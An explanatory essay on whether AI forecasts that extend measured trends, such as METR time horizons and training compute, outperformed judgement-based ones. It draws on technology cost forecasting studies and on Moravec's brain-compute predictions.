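# Did AI forecasts based on measured trends beat forecasts based on judgement?

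## How a trend becomes a forecast, and how to score it

Forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI) are claims about what AI systems will be able to do by some date, or when they will reach some level of ability. Governments, investors and AI developers plan around these forecasts, which differ by decades. Some forecasters extend a measured trend. The roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil compared the growth of computing power with the amount needed to match a human brain. Later forecasters have extended trends in the computing power used to train models, or in the length of the tasks models can finish. Other forecasts rely on the judgement of experts, practised forecasters or the field's critics.

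A curve-based forecast extends a measured trend by a stated rule, so anyone with the same data and rule gets the same answer. A judgement-based forecast comes from a person who states no such rule, even if they have looked at a great deal of data. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, makes nearly the same distinction between "model-based" and "judgment-based" forecasts.

### Straight lines on a logarithmic scale

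A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in every equal stretch of time. If it starts at H0 and doubles every T years, then after t years it stands at

H(t) = H0 × 2^(t/T)

On an ordinary graph this curve runs almost flat and then shoots upward, which makes it hard to extend by eye. Taking logarithms of both sides gives log2 H(t) = log2 H0 + t/T, a straight line that rises by one unit, or one doubling, in every period T. Charts of AI progress therefore usually have a vertical axis on which 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 are equally spaced. The slope of the line gives the doubling time, and extending the line gives the forecast.

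Small errors in a measured trend also grow as the trend is extended. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated that one measure of AI ability doubled every 196 days, or about seven months, from 2019 to 2025. Suppose some quantity starts at 1 and doubles exactly every seven months, but one forecaster estimates the doubling time at six months and another at eight.

| Doubling time used | After 1 year | After 5 years | After 10 years |
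|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 4.0 | 1,024 | 1,048,576 |
| 7 months (true) | 3.3 | 380 | about 145,000 |
| 8 months | 2.8 | 181 | 32,768 |

The difference would be too small to notice after a year, but after ten years the first forecast is too high by a factor of about seven and the second is too low by a factor of more than four.

An error in the starting level, by contrast, multiplies every later value by the same factor, however far ahead the forecast goes. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyses METR's data and examines both kinds of error. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, but one plausible systematic error could shift the measured levels by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. For a forecast of next year, uncertainty about the level matters far more. With a seven-month doubling time, a 10% error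 in the slope would take six to eight years to shift the forecast by as much.

Real trends also fluctuate. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) treats a technology's progress as a random walk in logarithms, in which each year brings the average change plus a random shock, and the shocks accumulate. The forecast error after τ years is then τ times the error in the estimated slope, plus the sum of every shock since the forecast. If the forecaster estimates the slope from only five yearly changes, the expected squared error is proportional to τ + τ²/5. It is 25 times as large at ten years as at one, so the typical error in logarithms is five times as large. In ordinary units, a typical miss of 1.3-fold after one year becomes one of about 3.7-fold after ten. The formula assumes that the underlying slope never changes, and errors would be larger if it did.

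### From computing power to a date

Few people care about the number of operations in a training run for its own sake. They want to know when AI will write software unaided, or do most jobs. Getting from a measured input to a date of that kind takes four steps:

1. Project an input, such as training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model.
2. Convert the input into measured performance, such as a score on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks for comparing models.
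3. Convert measured performance into useful ability.
4. Choose the level of ability that counts as the milestone.

Projecting the input takes judgement, even though it looks like the mechanical part. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, puts the growth of training compute for leading models at roughly fourfold to sixfold a year since 2010. Compounded over ten years, the two ends of that range differ by a factor of 58. A forecaster has to choose a rate within the range and decide whether there will be enough money and electricity to sustain it for a decade.

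Less data supports the conversion of compute into performance than the charts suggest. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) compiled a record of 62 AI systems, of which only seven had both an estimate of training compute and a METR measurement. Most of the closed systems, whose developers do not release the model itself, had no public compute estimate. The 62 systems are a selected sample, but anyone fitting task length against compute from public data will face much the same gap.

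Many forecasters avoid the problem by plotting performance directly against time. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which places many benchmarks on one scale of capability, extends a trend of 0.55 units a year to project a gain of about 1.65 units over three years. This avoids the errors of one conversion but, as the paper acknowledges, leaves out the causes of progress, so forecasters can't tell from the fitted line whether compute growth will slow or AI will begin to speed up AI research.

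The forecaster must also choose the shape of the curve. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains why the organisation fits an exponential to its time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, at which an AI succeeds half the time. An exponential fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. The logistic curve, which is S-shaped and levels off at a ceiling, was a poor choice because its early part looks just like an exponential, so tiny differences in the data produce very different ceilings. This is a sensible reason not to estimate a ceiling, but it doesn't show that there is none.

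Measuring progress by how long tasks take people can also be misleading. On a logarithmic chart, going from 3 minutes to 30 looks as big as going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found the first jump much easier, because tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes hardly differ in difficulty for an AI.

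Turning measured performance into useful ability is harder by formula. METR warns that an eight-hour time horizon would not mean that AI can automate all jobs. Its human timings come from people new to the task, who are slower than an employee who knows the project. The tasks are mostly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They also have clear instructions and automatic marking, whereas most jobs involve other people and results that no program can grade. A forecaster who wants a date for automated office work has to estimate how much less useful AI would be under real job conditions, usually without a measured trend to base that estimate on.

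The choice of milestone can affect a forecast more than all the earlier steps. In a 2023 survey cited by Sarma and colleagues, AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Those forecasts were based on judgement, but forecasts based on trends also depend on this choice. Bio Anchors, a 2020 model of when AI might transform the economy, used candidate compute requirements ranging from about 10^24 to 10^52 operations, and its author had to decide how much weight to give each one.

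Judgement enters at every step, so the two kinds of forecast are the ends of a range. One model in Epoch AI's review, which predicts when a computer will emulate a whole human brain, is near the middle. It runs a formal simulation, but its answer depends heavily on subjectively chosen probability distributions. At the judgement end, people who give only a personal estimate have often read the models first.

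Forecasters occasionally show which part of a forecast comes from the trend and which from judgement, though most do not. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, recalls a forecast made that January for the longest time horizon at the end of the year. Extending the 2019 to 2025 trend gave somewhat less than 20 hours, but Cotra thought growth might have sped up and raised the median to 24. The trend estimate and the adjustment based on judgement can be scored separately.

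### Keeping score

The natural way to score a forecast of a quantity is to divide the larger of the forecast and the outcome by the smaller, and to note whether the forecast was too high or too low. A forecast of 10 hours against an outcome of 20 is low by a factor of two, and so is a forecast of 1,000 against 2,000. Subtracting one from the other would make the second error look a hundred times larger.

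For a forecast of a date, the measure is the error in years. On a steady trend the two measures are the same thing in different units:

error in years = T × log2(error as a factor)

The forecaster in the table who used a doubling time of six months instead of seven overestimated the ten-year level by a factor of seven, but the quantity reaches the predicted level only 20 months late. People who disagree about whether such a forecast was "wildly wrong" or "basically right" may be using different measures. For a quantity that doubles every five years, a factor of seven would mean a delay of 14 years.

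Errors in the separate steps of a forecast can also cancel out. Someone who projects a tenth of the actual compute, and also thinks the milestone needs a tenth of what it really does, will get the date right. Each step is worth scoring separately if the forecaster has published it.

Many forecasts give probabilities, which can be scored with the Brier score. This is the square of the difference between the stated probability and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better, so an 80% forecast scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not. The score is "proper", which means that forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they believe. Someone who believes in a 70% chance can expect a score of 0.21 by stating 70%, and 0.30 by claiming certainty. The score is less good at separating small probabilities. If a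 surprise occurs, forecasters who gave it 2% and 10% score 0.96 and 0.81, although the second gave it five times the chance. In such cases the ratio of their probabilities is more informative. Forecasts given as ranges can be scored by counting how many contain the outcome, which should be about eight in ten for a forecaster's 80% ranges.

These numbers mean little without a naive baseline, a mechanical forecast that any method ought to beat. The simplest is "no change", which can be hard to beat. *Low-hanging fruit*, a chapter of a forecasting textbook, cites a study across several businesses in which half of the forecasts failed to improve on it. But in a field where the main quantities double every year or faster, "no change" is far too easy to beat, and the proper baseline is "the trend continues". Many curve-based forecasts are themselves this baseline, so they deserve credit if the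 trend held when others expected it to break. A judgement-based forecast should be scored on what it adds to the baseline, which for Cotra is the move from just under 20 hours to 24.

### Traps in the record

Remembering only the famous hits makes forecasters look more skilled than they are. Suppose 100 people each guess the year of some milestone, and their guesses are spread evenly over 50 years. If the milestone happens in that period, two of them will get the year exactly right without any skill, and people will later quote those two. Collecting all the forecasts of a given type before looking at how they turned out avoids this problem.

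Vague wording does as much harm. Sarma and colleagues note that past predictions about AI mostly had vague targets and that nobody tracked them systematically. But precise wording has a drawback too. Forecasting platforms need questions that somebody can settle, so they ask about something narrower than "human-level AI". A narrower target is easier to reach, so the resulting dates are probably earlier than answers to the broad question would be.

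Some forecasts are not yet due, so counting failures to date favours people who expected a long wait. In December 2026, a prediction of human-level AI by 2020 can already have proved too early, but a prediction of 2060 cannot. Scoring what each forecast implied for the present, such as the training compute or benchmark score it required by now, partly corrects for this.

Forecasters who grade themselves choose the wording, the evidence and when to grade. Cotra graded her January forecast in March 2026, ten months early, and judged it much too conservative. A forecaster's verdict is easier to trust when it goes against them, but this one relied on a measurement of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

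The test used to measure progress may also change between the forecast and the outcome. Costa compared seven systems on the old and new versions of METR's task suite and found that one doubling on the old scale matched about 1.2 doublings on the new one. A forecast of ten doublings that was correct on the old scale would therefore look too low by a factor of about four on the new one. Seven systems are too few to settle whether the two versions give different growth rates. METR's comparison over the whole period gave a doubling time of 196 days for both, but it had to reuse old estimates for the earliest models. The problem is likely to grow, because METR regards measurements above 16 hours on that suite as unreliable. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) also reported that these capabilities were getting harder to measure.

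### What counts as promotion

Promotion here means a claim shaped by the speaker's interest in having it believed. That interest may be money, a research grant, a political cause or a reputation for scepticism, so a claim that AI will disappoint can also be promotion. Farmer and Lafond list "vested interest" among the things that bias expert opinion, along with herding and shared information. Sarma and colleagues point out that the companies that invest most in AI are often those that announce the shortest timelines. Their spending is therefore not independent confirmation of their predictions.

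When a speaker has an interest in a forecast, outsiders can check whether the speaker named a milestone precise enough to be clearly missed, gave a probability, and kept to the same curve after it turned unfavourable. Citing a curve is not enough, because the speaker can choose the years to fit, the benchmark to plot and the milestone to project towards. Outsiders cannot inspect motives directly, and having an interest does not prove that it shaped the claim.

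A claim can be correct even if the person promoting it stands to benefit, and promoting it can even help make it come true. Gordon Moore observed that the number of transistors on a chip doubled steadily, and the industry adopted that trend as a planning target. He called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", since every firm knew it would fall behind its competitors if it didn't keep up with the trend.

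## What other technologies show about extrapolation and expert opinion

Transistors, solar panels and wind turbines have decades of price records, and people have been forecasting technologies like these for about as long. Researchers can now check many of those forecasts against what happened, so they can compare extrapolation with expert opinion on a larger scale than is yet possible for AI.

*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) tested whether a forecast's method, or any of eight other attributes, affected its accuracy. Only the method and the time horizon had a statistically significant effect. Quantitative methods beat qualitative ones, and short-range forecasts beat long-range ones. However, the events experts predicted came true more often, while the quantitative forecasts were closer on the date. Errors in timing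 were as likely to be early as late, so adding a few years to every forecast would not have improved them.

The team graded existing forecasts and did not put the same questions to both methods, so the comparison was not like for like. People may use trend-fitting mostly where a good trend exists. A related 2012 report, which one of the four authors prepared for the US Office of the Secretary of Defense, also favoured trend methods for predicting timing, according to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026).

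The evidence is thinner for forecasts ten or more years ahead. *How feasible is long-range forecasting?*, by Luke Muehlhauser for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, concludes that we can learn little from old long-range forecasts, because most are too vague to score and few include probabilities. Muehlhauser also commissioned a follow-up from the researchers behind the Fye study, but found it hard to learn from too.

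### A hundred predictions from 1967

In *The Year 2000*, published in 1967, the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 technical innovations they thought very likely by the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, asked eight experts to grade them. About 80% of the forecasts in computing and communications were right, compared with at most about 50% in any of the other eight fields, which included transport, health, materials, defence and aerospace.

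The judges used a five-point scale, from "Bingo" for a remarkable prediction that had come true to "What?" for a baffling one. A forecast passed if its average grade was 2 ("Okay") or better, and about 45 of the 100 did (Muehlhauser 2016, *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*). The best forecasts included cheap worldwide communication and the pervasive use of computers in business, and the worst included human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives.

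Albright's explanation is that computing and communications already had sustained trends of rising capability and falling cost in 1967. Better components made more complex applications possible. Lower costs let more people experiment, and their improvements kept the trends going. Fye and colleagues also found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than others, although their data did not show why.

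This supports curve-based forecasting less than it seems to. Kahn and Wiener included an innovation if "a responsible opinion" held that it was very likely, so the 80% measures the accuracy of judgement in a field with steady trends. A strong past trend also did not guarantee an accurate forecast. The economist John Kay points out that anyone in 1966 who had projected the historical pace of change in materials, transport and drugs would have expected far more than happened. Electronics was the exception. Albright's advice to look for sustained trends is harder to follow before we know which trends will last.

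Muehlhauser adds that nobody polled other experts about the same 100 innovations in 1967, so there is no baseline for judging which predictions were obvious at the time. Kahn and Wiener do seem to have been badly overconfident. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the estimates on their list, about twice the share that came true.

### Experts against "more of the same"

Collins, in *Expert Political Judgment*, describes how the psychologist Philip Tetlock spent almost 20 years asking experts to forecast political and economic events by dividing ten points among three possible outcomes. For example, experts forecast whether a government would lose ground, hold its position or gain at the next election, or which of three ranges GDP growth would fall into. Tetlock then compared their scores with a baseline of simple rules that always predicted more of the same.

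The experts made about 28,000 predictions. On average they did slightly better than random guessing and slightly worse than the simple rules, according to an essay in Cato Unbound. Collins's *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* reports that formal statistical models, which predict a quantity from its own recent values and those of related quantities, beat the experts by a wide margin. Experts who drew on many ideas and changed their minds readily did better than those who applied one big theory to everything.

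Most of the questions were about outcomes one, three or five years ahead. Tetlock said in a 2015 class published by Edge that even when people beat chance at five years, they do no better than simple extrapolation. But he rejects the popular conclusion that experts are useless. In *Fireside chat with Philip Tetlock*, he limits the finding to certain categories of question. *Long range subjective probability*, a later paper that reuses his data, says reviewers often exaggerated how poorly the experts did.

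Simple rules also did well in a 2022 tournament that included questions about AI. But we can't infer from Tetlock's result which way AI experts are likely to err, because "more of the same" often means little change in politics but means enormous change for a technology on an exponential trend. An expert who expects less change than the trend implies may be too cautious or may have spotted a real obstacle.

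### Energy costs, where both methods were too pessimistic

*Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) is the closest thing to a direct comparison of the two methods, in this case for energy. It covers six technologies that had both expert forecasts and observed costs: nuclear power, solar modules, onshore wind, offshore wind and two kinds of electrolysis cell, which split water to make hydrogen. The expert forecasts came from elicitations, which are structured surveys where specialists give a range of likely values. The other forecasts came from four statistical models that used only past data. Both sets were compared with costs in 2019.

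The models did better than the experts. Their ranges from the 5th to the 95th percentile contained the observed cost much more often, and their medians were closer for five of the six technologies. However, both methods underestimated progress. One of the researchers told CMCC, in *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, that the median forecasts were higher than the actual 2019 cost in five of the six cases. The team thinks this was probably because new policies, along with social and market forces, changed the whole energy sector, which neither past data nor expert opinion had captured.

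These six results are not independent, because the same policies lowered the costs of several technologies at once. The forecasts also extended no more than ten years ahead. The researchers warn against concluding that models beat experts in general.

The width of the ranges mattered for wind power because only a wide range would have included the actual fall in costs. Experts surveyed in 2015 expected costs to fall far more slowly than they did, and by 2020 experts' forecasts of costs in 2050 were 50% lower, according to *Expert Elicitation Survey Predicts 37% to 49% Declines in Wind Energy Costs*, by Beiter, Wiser and colleagues. A technical brief from Berkeley Lab shows that actual costs fell below even the low-cost case that the 2015 experts had given a 10% probability. Extending the earlier trend would also have been too pessimistic, because over those five years costs fell two to four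 times as fast with each doubling of installed capacity as they had over the long term.

Experts may make cautious forecasts for social reasons. Gambhir, who studies energy cost forecasts, told Quartz in *Is solar power getting cheaper?* that experts risk ridicule if they predict an 80% fall in cost over ten years, even though the cost of solar had fallen that fast. Experts can also be too optimistic. Farmer and Lafond note that for several decades, forecasts of the cost of US nuclear power were too low by a factor of about three.

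Experts can also supply part of a curve-based forecast. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes work in which researchers asked experts about two things they could judge reliably: how complex a technology's design was and how much customisation it needed. They did not ask about future costs. A formula based on other technologies then converted the experts' ratings into a rate of cost decline. For solar and wind power, the projected ranges overlapped with actual costs by 83–100%.

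### How quickly a price forecast goes wrong

Farmer and Lafond's random walk also gives the size of the error to expect from a price trend. With y for the natural logarithm of a technology's cost, μ for its average yearly change (the drift) and n for the year's random shock, the model is

y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + n(t)

The forecast for τ years ahead is the latest value plus τ times the estimated drift, which is the average yearly change over the last m years. It starts from the latest value because shocks in this model are permanent, so the forecaster does not expect a price that jumped last year to fall back to the old line. The usual method, fitting a straight line through all the points, assumes that the price will fall back. In Farmer and Lafond's tests, that method was less accurate on average, especially over short periods.

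If K is the estimated standard deviation of the yearly shocks, the expected squared error is

K² × (m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

More data shrinks τ²/m, the part due to error in estimating the drift, but not τ, the part due to new shocks. The fraction in the middle increases the expected error further because K is estimated from a short record.

For solar modules, Farmer and Lafond estimated a drift of −0.10, or a fall of roughly 10% a year, and a K of 0.15. Putting that K into the formula gives these typical misses, as factors:

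| Yearly changes used | 1 year ahead | 5 years ahead | 10 years ahead | 20 years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.3 | 2.0 | 3.2 | 8.3 |
| 10 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 2.1 | 3.7 |
| 33 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 2.4 |

More historical data makes little difference to a one-year forecast, but it reduces the typical error of a 20-year forecast from a factor of eight to less than two and a half.

Farmer and Lafond tested the formula by going back to past dates and forecasting the costs of 53 technologies from the previous five yearly changes. They made 6,391 forecasts, looking up to 20 years ahead. The errors grew with the length of the forecast much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. The model matched the errors once it allowed part of the effect of a good or bad year to carry over into the next. There were also signs that progress more than 11 years ahead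 tended to be slower than forecast.

The choice of sample makes extrapolation look better than it should. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs showed no statistically significant improvement, including nuclear electricity. They judged this from the full record, which a forecaster at the time would not have had. The test therefore measures how well trends predict costs for technologies that kept improving, and leaves out the risk of choosing one that doesn't.

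Their solar forecast has held up well so far. Extending the trend from $0.82 per watt in 2013 gives about $0.30 for 2023. *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (Baumgärtner and Farmer, 2026) gives a typical module cost of $0.26 for that year. The forecast was too high by less than a third, even after adjusting for inflation.

The choice of curve has made little difference to accuracy. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) tested six formulas on 62 technologies. Wright's law, in which cost depends on how much of a product the industry has ever made, was the most accurate. Moore's law, in which cost falls steadily with time, was close behind, as Scientific American reported in *Moore's Law Found to Apply Beyond Transistors*. In *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), the two laws usually erred in the same direction and by similar amounts, because production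 has tended to grow exponentially, and when it does the two laws give the same forecast.

Forecasts from Moore's law and Wright's law will diverge when growth in production slows. Baumgärtner and Farmer calculate that solar and wind would supply all useful energy by about 2036 at current growth rates, so growth has to slow before then. Moore's law gives a cost for solar electricity of about $8 per megawatt-hour in 2050, while Wright's law gives $12 to $15 under plausible scenarios for production.

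Wind turbine prices have fallen by about 4% a year since 1980, but the remaining investment costs, such as installation and permits, have not fallen. Baumgärtner and Farmer therefore expect the total cost of wind power to level off at about $35 per megawatt-hour. A forecaster who extended only the trend in total cost would miss this.

### From prices to AI

These results apply most directly to quantities such as the price of computing power or the amount developers use in training. But even a price has to be measured in a stable unit. Nagy and colleagues point out that a modern transistor may perform quite differently from an early one, and Farmer and Lafond had the same trouble with television sets, which improved greatly in quality. They call the search for unchanging units a "ubiquitous problem". The problem is worse for AI benchmarks, because developers replace old tests as models master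 them.

The bigger difference is that human-level AI is a less clearly defined milestone than a price. Farmer and Lafond imagine a rival to solar that costs a third as much and never gets cheaper. Their solar trend would reach the rival's price in about 11 years, so under their model, solar has an even chance of being cheaper by then. They can calculate this because the rival's price is a known point on the same scale as the trend. "Human-level AI" is not a point on any measured scale. A forecaster can translate it into, say, a length of task, but if the right length is uncertain by a factor of 1,000, that alone spreads the date over nearly six years at one doubling every seven months. The price studies can't reduce that uncertainty because none of them involved an uncertain milestone.

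AI is also improving faster than any of the 53 technologies in the price data. The fastest of those was DNA sequencing, whose cost halved about every ten months, while METR's time horizon has doubled about every seven. Farmer and Lafond found that technologies that improve faster also have larger random shocks. If that relationship holds for AI, and for ability as well as price, a forecast based on the six yearly changes from 2019 to 2025 would typically be off by a factor of about 37 in the level five years later, or by about three years in the date that level is reached.

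## Forecasts from the computing power of the brain, 1965 to 2019

Moravec and Kurzweil tried to set a milestone for human-level AI on the same scale as the trend, as the price studies had done. They estimated how many operations per second a human brain performs, then extended the falling price of computing to see when a machine that powerful would become affordable. Earlier AI forecasters had mostly relied on judgement.

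### Simon, Minsky and the first dated claims

In a 1957 lecture written with Allen Newell, Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, made four predictions for the next ten years (reprinted in Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived*, 2020). A computer would become world chess champion, prove an important new theorem and write music that critics valued, and most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs. Simon pointed to recent programs and the speed of research, but he didn't measure that speed or use a rule to extrapolate from it. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, 30 years after the deadline.

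Simon's best-known forecast was that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Muehlhauser (2016), in a study of past AI forecasts, traced it to 1960, though people often date it to 1965. In the same passage, Simon expected people to keep an economic advantage in some jobs, such as operating earth-moving equipment or serving customers face to face, so he may have meant something less than human-level AI. The technical claim was still wrong when the twenty years ended in 1980.

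Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating AI would be "substantially solved" within a generation. *Life* magazine quoted him in 1970 as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying this, and another researcher who had spent time with the reporter complained of imaginary quotations, so a fair scorer would leave out the 1970 quotation.

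The mathematician I. J. Good revised his dates in print. In 1962 he guessed that machines would outdo people at science by 1978. By 1970 he expected an "ultraintelligent machine" in about 1994, give or take ten years. Over those eight years, the wait he predicted grew from 16 years to 24.

These men were more optimistic than most of their colleagues. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, which Muehlhauser reproduces, 27% expected human-level AI within 20 years, 32% expected it in 20 to 50 years, and 42% correctly expected it to take more than 50 years.

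### How far ahead people place human-level AI

*How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) analysed 257 predictions about AI going back to 1950. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each to a single year, using the midpoint when a forecaster gave a range. In 34 of the 95, the date was 16 to 25 years after the prediction. The 15 predictions that had already failed followed much the same pattern.

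Armstrong and Sotala also used the collection to test a popular theory that people predict AI will arrive near the end of their own lives, just in time to save them. They rejected the theory because only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

Armstrong and Sotala's most quoted finding, that experts and non-experts gave indistinguishable dates, came from a spreadsheet error. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the public data had no column separating experts from non-experts. The pair had apparently used a column that recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority or on something else, such as a model, so several people, including Moravec and Kurzweil, appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction.

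Armstrong then regrouped the predictions by the forecasters' occupation. Among researchers who worked explicitly on general AI, 54% chose a date 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 47% of futurists and 27% of other AI researchers. The groups are small, but "about twenty years away" seems to have been more typical of enthusiasts than of the field as a whole.

In a cleaned version of the data, AI Impacts (2015) found almost no relationship between when people made a prediction and how long they expected to wait (a correlation of 0.13). If forecasters had been converging on a fixed date, the expected wait should have shrunk over the decades. However, most of the predictions came within twenty years of one another, so there was little time for a change to show.

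The collection is also a poor sample of opinion. Muehlhauser found that about 70% of the forecasts in the cleaned version came from the earliest AI scientists, a close circle of 1990s futurists, or people whom one writer interviewed in 2011 and 2012. People who volunteer a date also tend to have something exciting to say. AI Impacts found that public statements gave dates roughly a decade earlier than surveys of similar people did.

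The collection has only three dated forecasts of human-level AI made between 1971 and 1992, two by Moravec and one by the AI scientist David Waltz. All three projected the growth of computing power forward to an estimate of the brain's computing power.

### Moravec's arithmetic

Moravec came to the question through his work on robot vision. In the 1970s his laboratory used a PDP-10 mainframe, which was far too slow to interpret images as they arrived. In *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE*, Moravec (1976) tried to estimate how much faster a computer would need to be.

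He assumed that the eye sends the brain ten images a second, each of about a million points. The visual cortex is about a thousand times as thick as the layer of neurons that performs one simple operation on an image, so he supposed that it performs a thousand operations on each. That makes 10,000 whole-image operations a second. The PDP-10 needed 160 seconds for a single one, so it was too slow by a factor of

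10,000 × 160 = 1.6 million

A separate estimate, from 40 billion neurons that could each switch a thousand times a second, also came to about a million.

Moravec thought $1,000 would buy a small computer nearly as powerful as the PDP-10, so a million of them would cost $1 billion. The price of electronics had fallen tenfold every five years, and extending that trend would have cut the cost to $10 million by 1986. But he expected microprocessors to create a mass market and cut prices a hundredfold in the first five years, which gave $1 million by that year. His forecast looked like an extrapolation, but his judgement about microprocessors made it five years earlier than the trend implied.

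In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Moravec began with the retina because robot vision programs already did a similar job. He estimated that the retina performs a billion operations a second, and scaled up by the number of neurons to get 10 trillion for the whole brain. If prices kept falling at the same rate, a $10 million supercomputer would reach that speed before 2010, and a $1,000 personal computer by 2030.

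Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, gives the retina calculation in full. The retina detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second. A vision program takes about 100 instructions for each detection:

1,000,000 × 10 × 100 = 1 billion instructions per second

Moravec estimated that matching the retina would take 1,000 MIPS, or millions of instructions per second. The brain has about 100,000 times the volume of the retina, so he estimated that matching the brain would take 100 million MIPS, or 100 trillion instructions per second.

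That was ten times his 1988 figure. Moravec (2004) explains in *Robot Predictions Evolution* that he had switched from counting neurons to comparing volumes, because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina. New data also showed that computing costs had begun to fall faster. The two changes roughly cancelled out, and the date for a $1,000 machine stayed at about 2030.

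Anders Sandberg, a researcher who commented on the 1998 paper, doubted that the retina was a good guide to the rest of the brain. He noted that the brain has only 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina, which would mean as little as 1 million MIPS. His own estimate, based on the connections between groups of neurons, was 10 billion MIPS. The highest of these figures is 10,000 times the lowest, or about 13 doublings. Moravec thought computer power was doubling every 12 to 18 months, which is fast enough that even this large a disagreement about the brain would change the forecast date by only 13 to 20 years.

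The doubling time mattered about as much. According to Moravec, computing power doubled every two years after the Second World War, every 18 months in the 1980s and every 12 months in the late 1990s. He estimated that the machines individual AI researchers used in 1998 ran at 500 MIPS. From there, a computer would reach 100 million MIPS in about 2016 if power doubled every 12 months, in 2024 if it doubled every 18 months and in 2033 if it doubled every two years. His forecast of "before 2030" therefore left room for growth to slow.

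### Did the hardware arrive on time?

A good check is the cluster of 1,100 Apple computers that Virginia Tech linked in 2004 for about $6 million. Moravec reports that it performed more than 10 trillion operations a second. For $1,000 machines, the closest comparison is a graphics card. Nvidia rates its RTX 2080 Ti, listed from $999 in 2018, at about 13 trillion operations a second, and its RTX 5090, listed at $1,999 in 2025, at about 105 trillion.

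| Forecast made | Operations per second | Price | Predicted | Reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1976 | about 1 trillion | $1 million | 1986 | by 2004 |
| 1988 | 10 trillion | $10 million | before 2010 | by 2004 |
| 1988 | 10 trillion | $1,000 | by 2030 | 2018 |
| 1998 | 100 trillion | $1,000 | before 2030 | not yet due; about $2,000 in 2025 |

The comparison makes the later forecasts look a little better than they should. A graphics card reaches its top speed only on work that can be split into many parallel parts, whereas Moravec used benchmarks of general-purpose computing. But running a neural network is parallel work, so the comparison is reasonable for AI.

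The 1976 forecast was too optimistic by a factor of about 10,000. In the mid-1980s a workstation with about the power of a PDP-10 cost $10,000, so $1 million bought a hundred of them instead of a million. Moravec's departure from the trend explains only a factor of ten, and most of the rest comes from his starting price. He had thought $1,000 would nearly buy a PDP-10's worth of computing in 1976, but his 1998 paper gives 1990 as the year when it did. With prices falling tenfold every five years, starting 14 years too early makes the forecast too optimistic by a factor of about 600.

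Moravec's later forecasts used a much longer price record and did well. In 2004, however, he misremembered one of them, recalling that *Mind Children* had predicted a $10,000 machine by 2020 or 2030. The book's forecast was $1,000 by 2030. Because of errors like this, anyone scoring old forecasts needs the original text.

### Did ability arrive with the hardware?

Supercomputers passed Moravec's 1988 estimate of the brain's computing power in the early 2000s and his 1998 estimate in 2005, but none came close to human-level intelligence. Moravec had anticipated this. He thought nobody would use a machine worth tens of millions of dollars to imitate one person, when people were plentiful and the machine could be simulating physics. He therefore expected that AI would have to wait until the hardware was cheap.

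He expected full human-level AI to arrive as soon as computers were powerful enough. In a simple model he wrote out for the economist Robin Hanson, 1,000 researchers each start with a 100-MIPS computer, and the computing power they can afford doubles every year. Full human-level AI arrives in year 20, when the standard computer reaches 100 million MIPS, with no extra time for discovering how to program it.

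Moravec drew his evidence from the history of the field. From 1960 to 1990 computers in general became 100,000 times as powerful, but AI programs still ran at about 1 MIPS. Funding was tight and the number of research groups grew, so they bought cheaper machines instead of faster ones, and progress was slow. After 1990 the power available to each researcher doubled yearly, and programs began to recognise speech and steer cars across the country. Moravec's forecasts from the 1970s had been too early, even for supercomputers, because he had assumed spending on the scale of the Apollo programme or the nuclear weapons laboratories, which never came. Forecasters can use falling prices to estimate what a given budget will buy, but not how large the budget will be.

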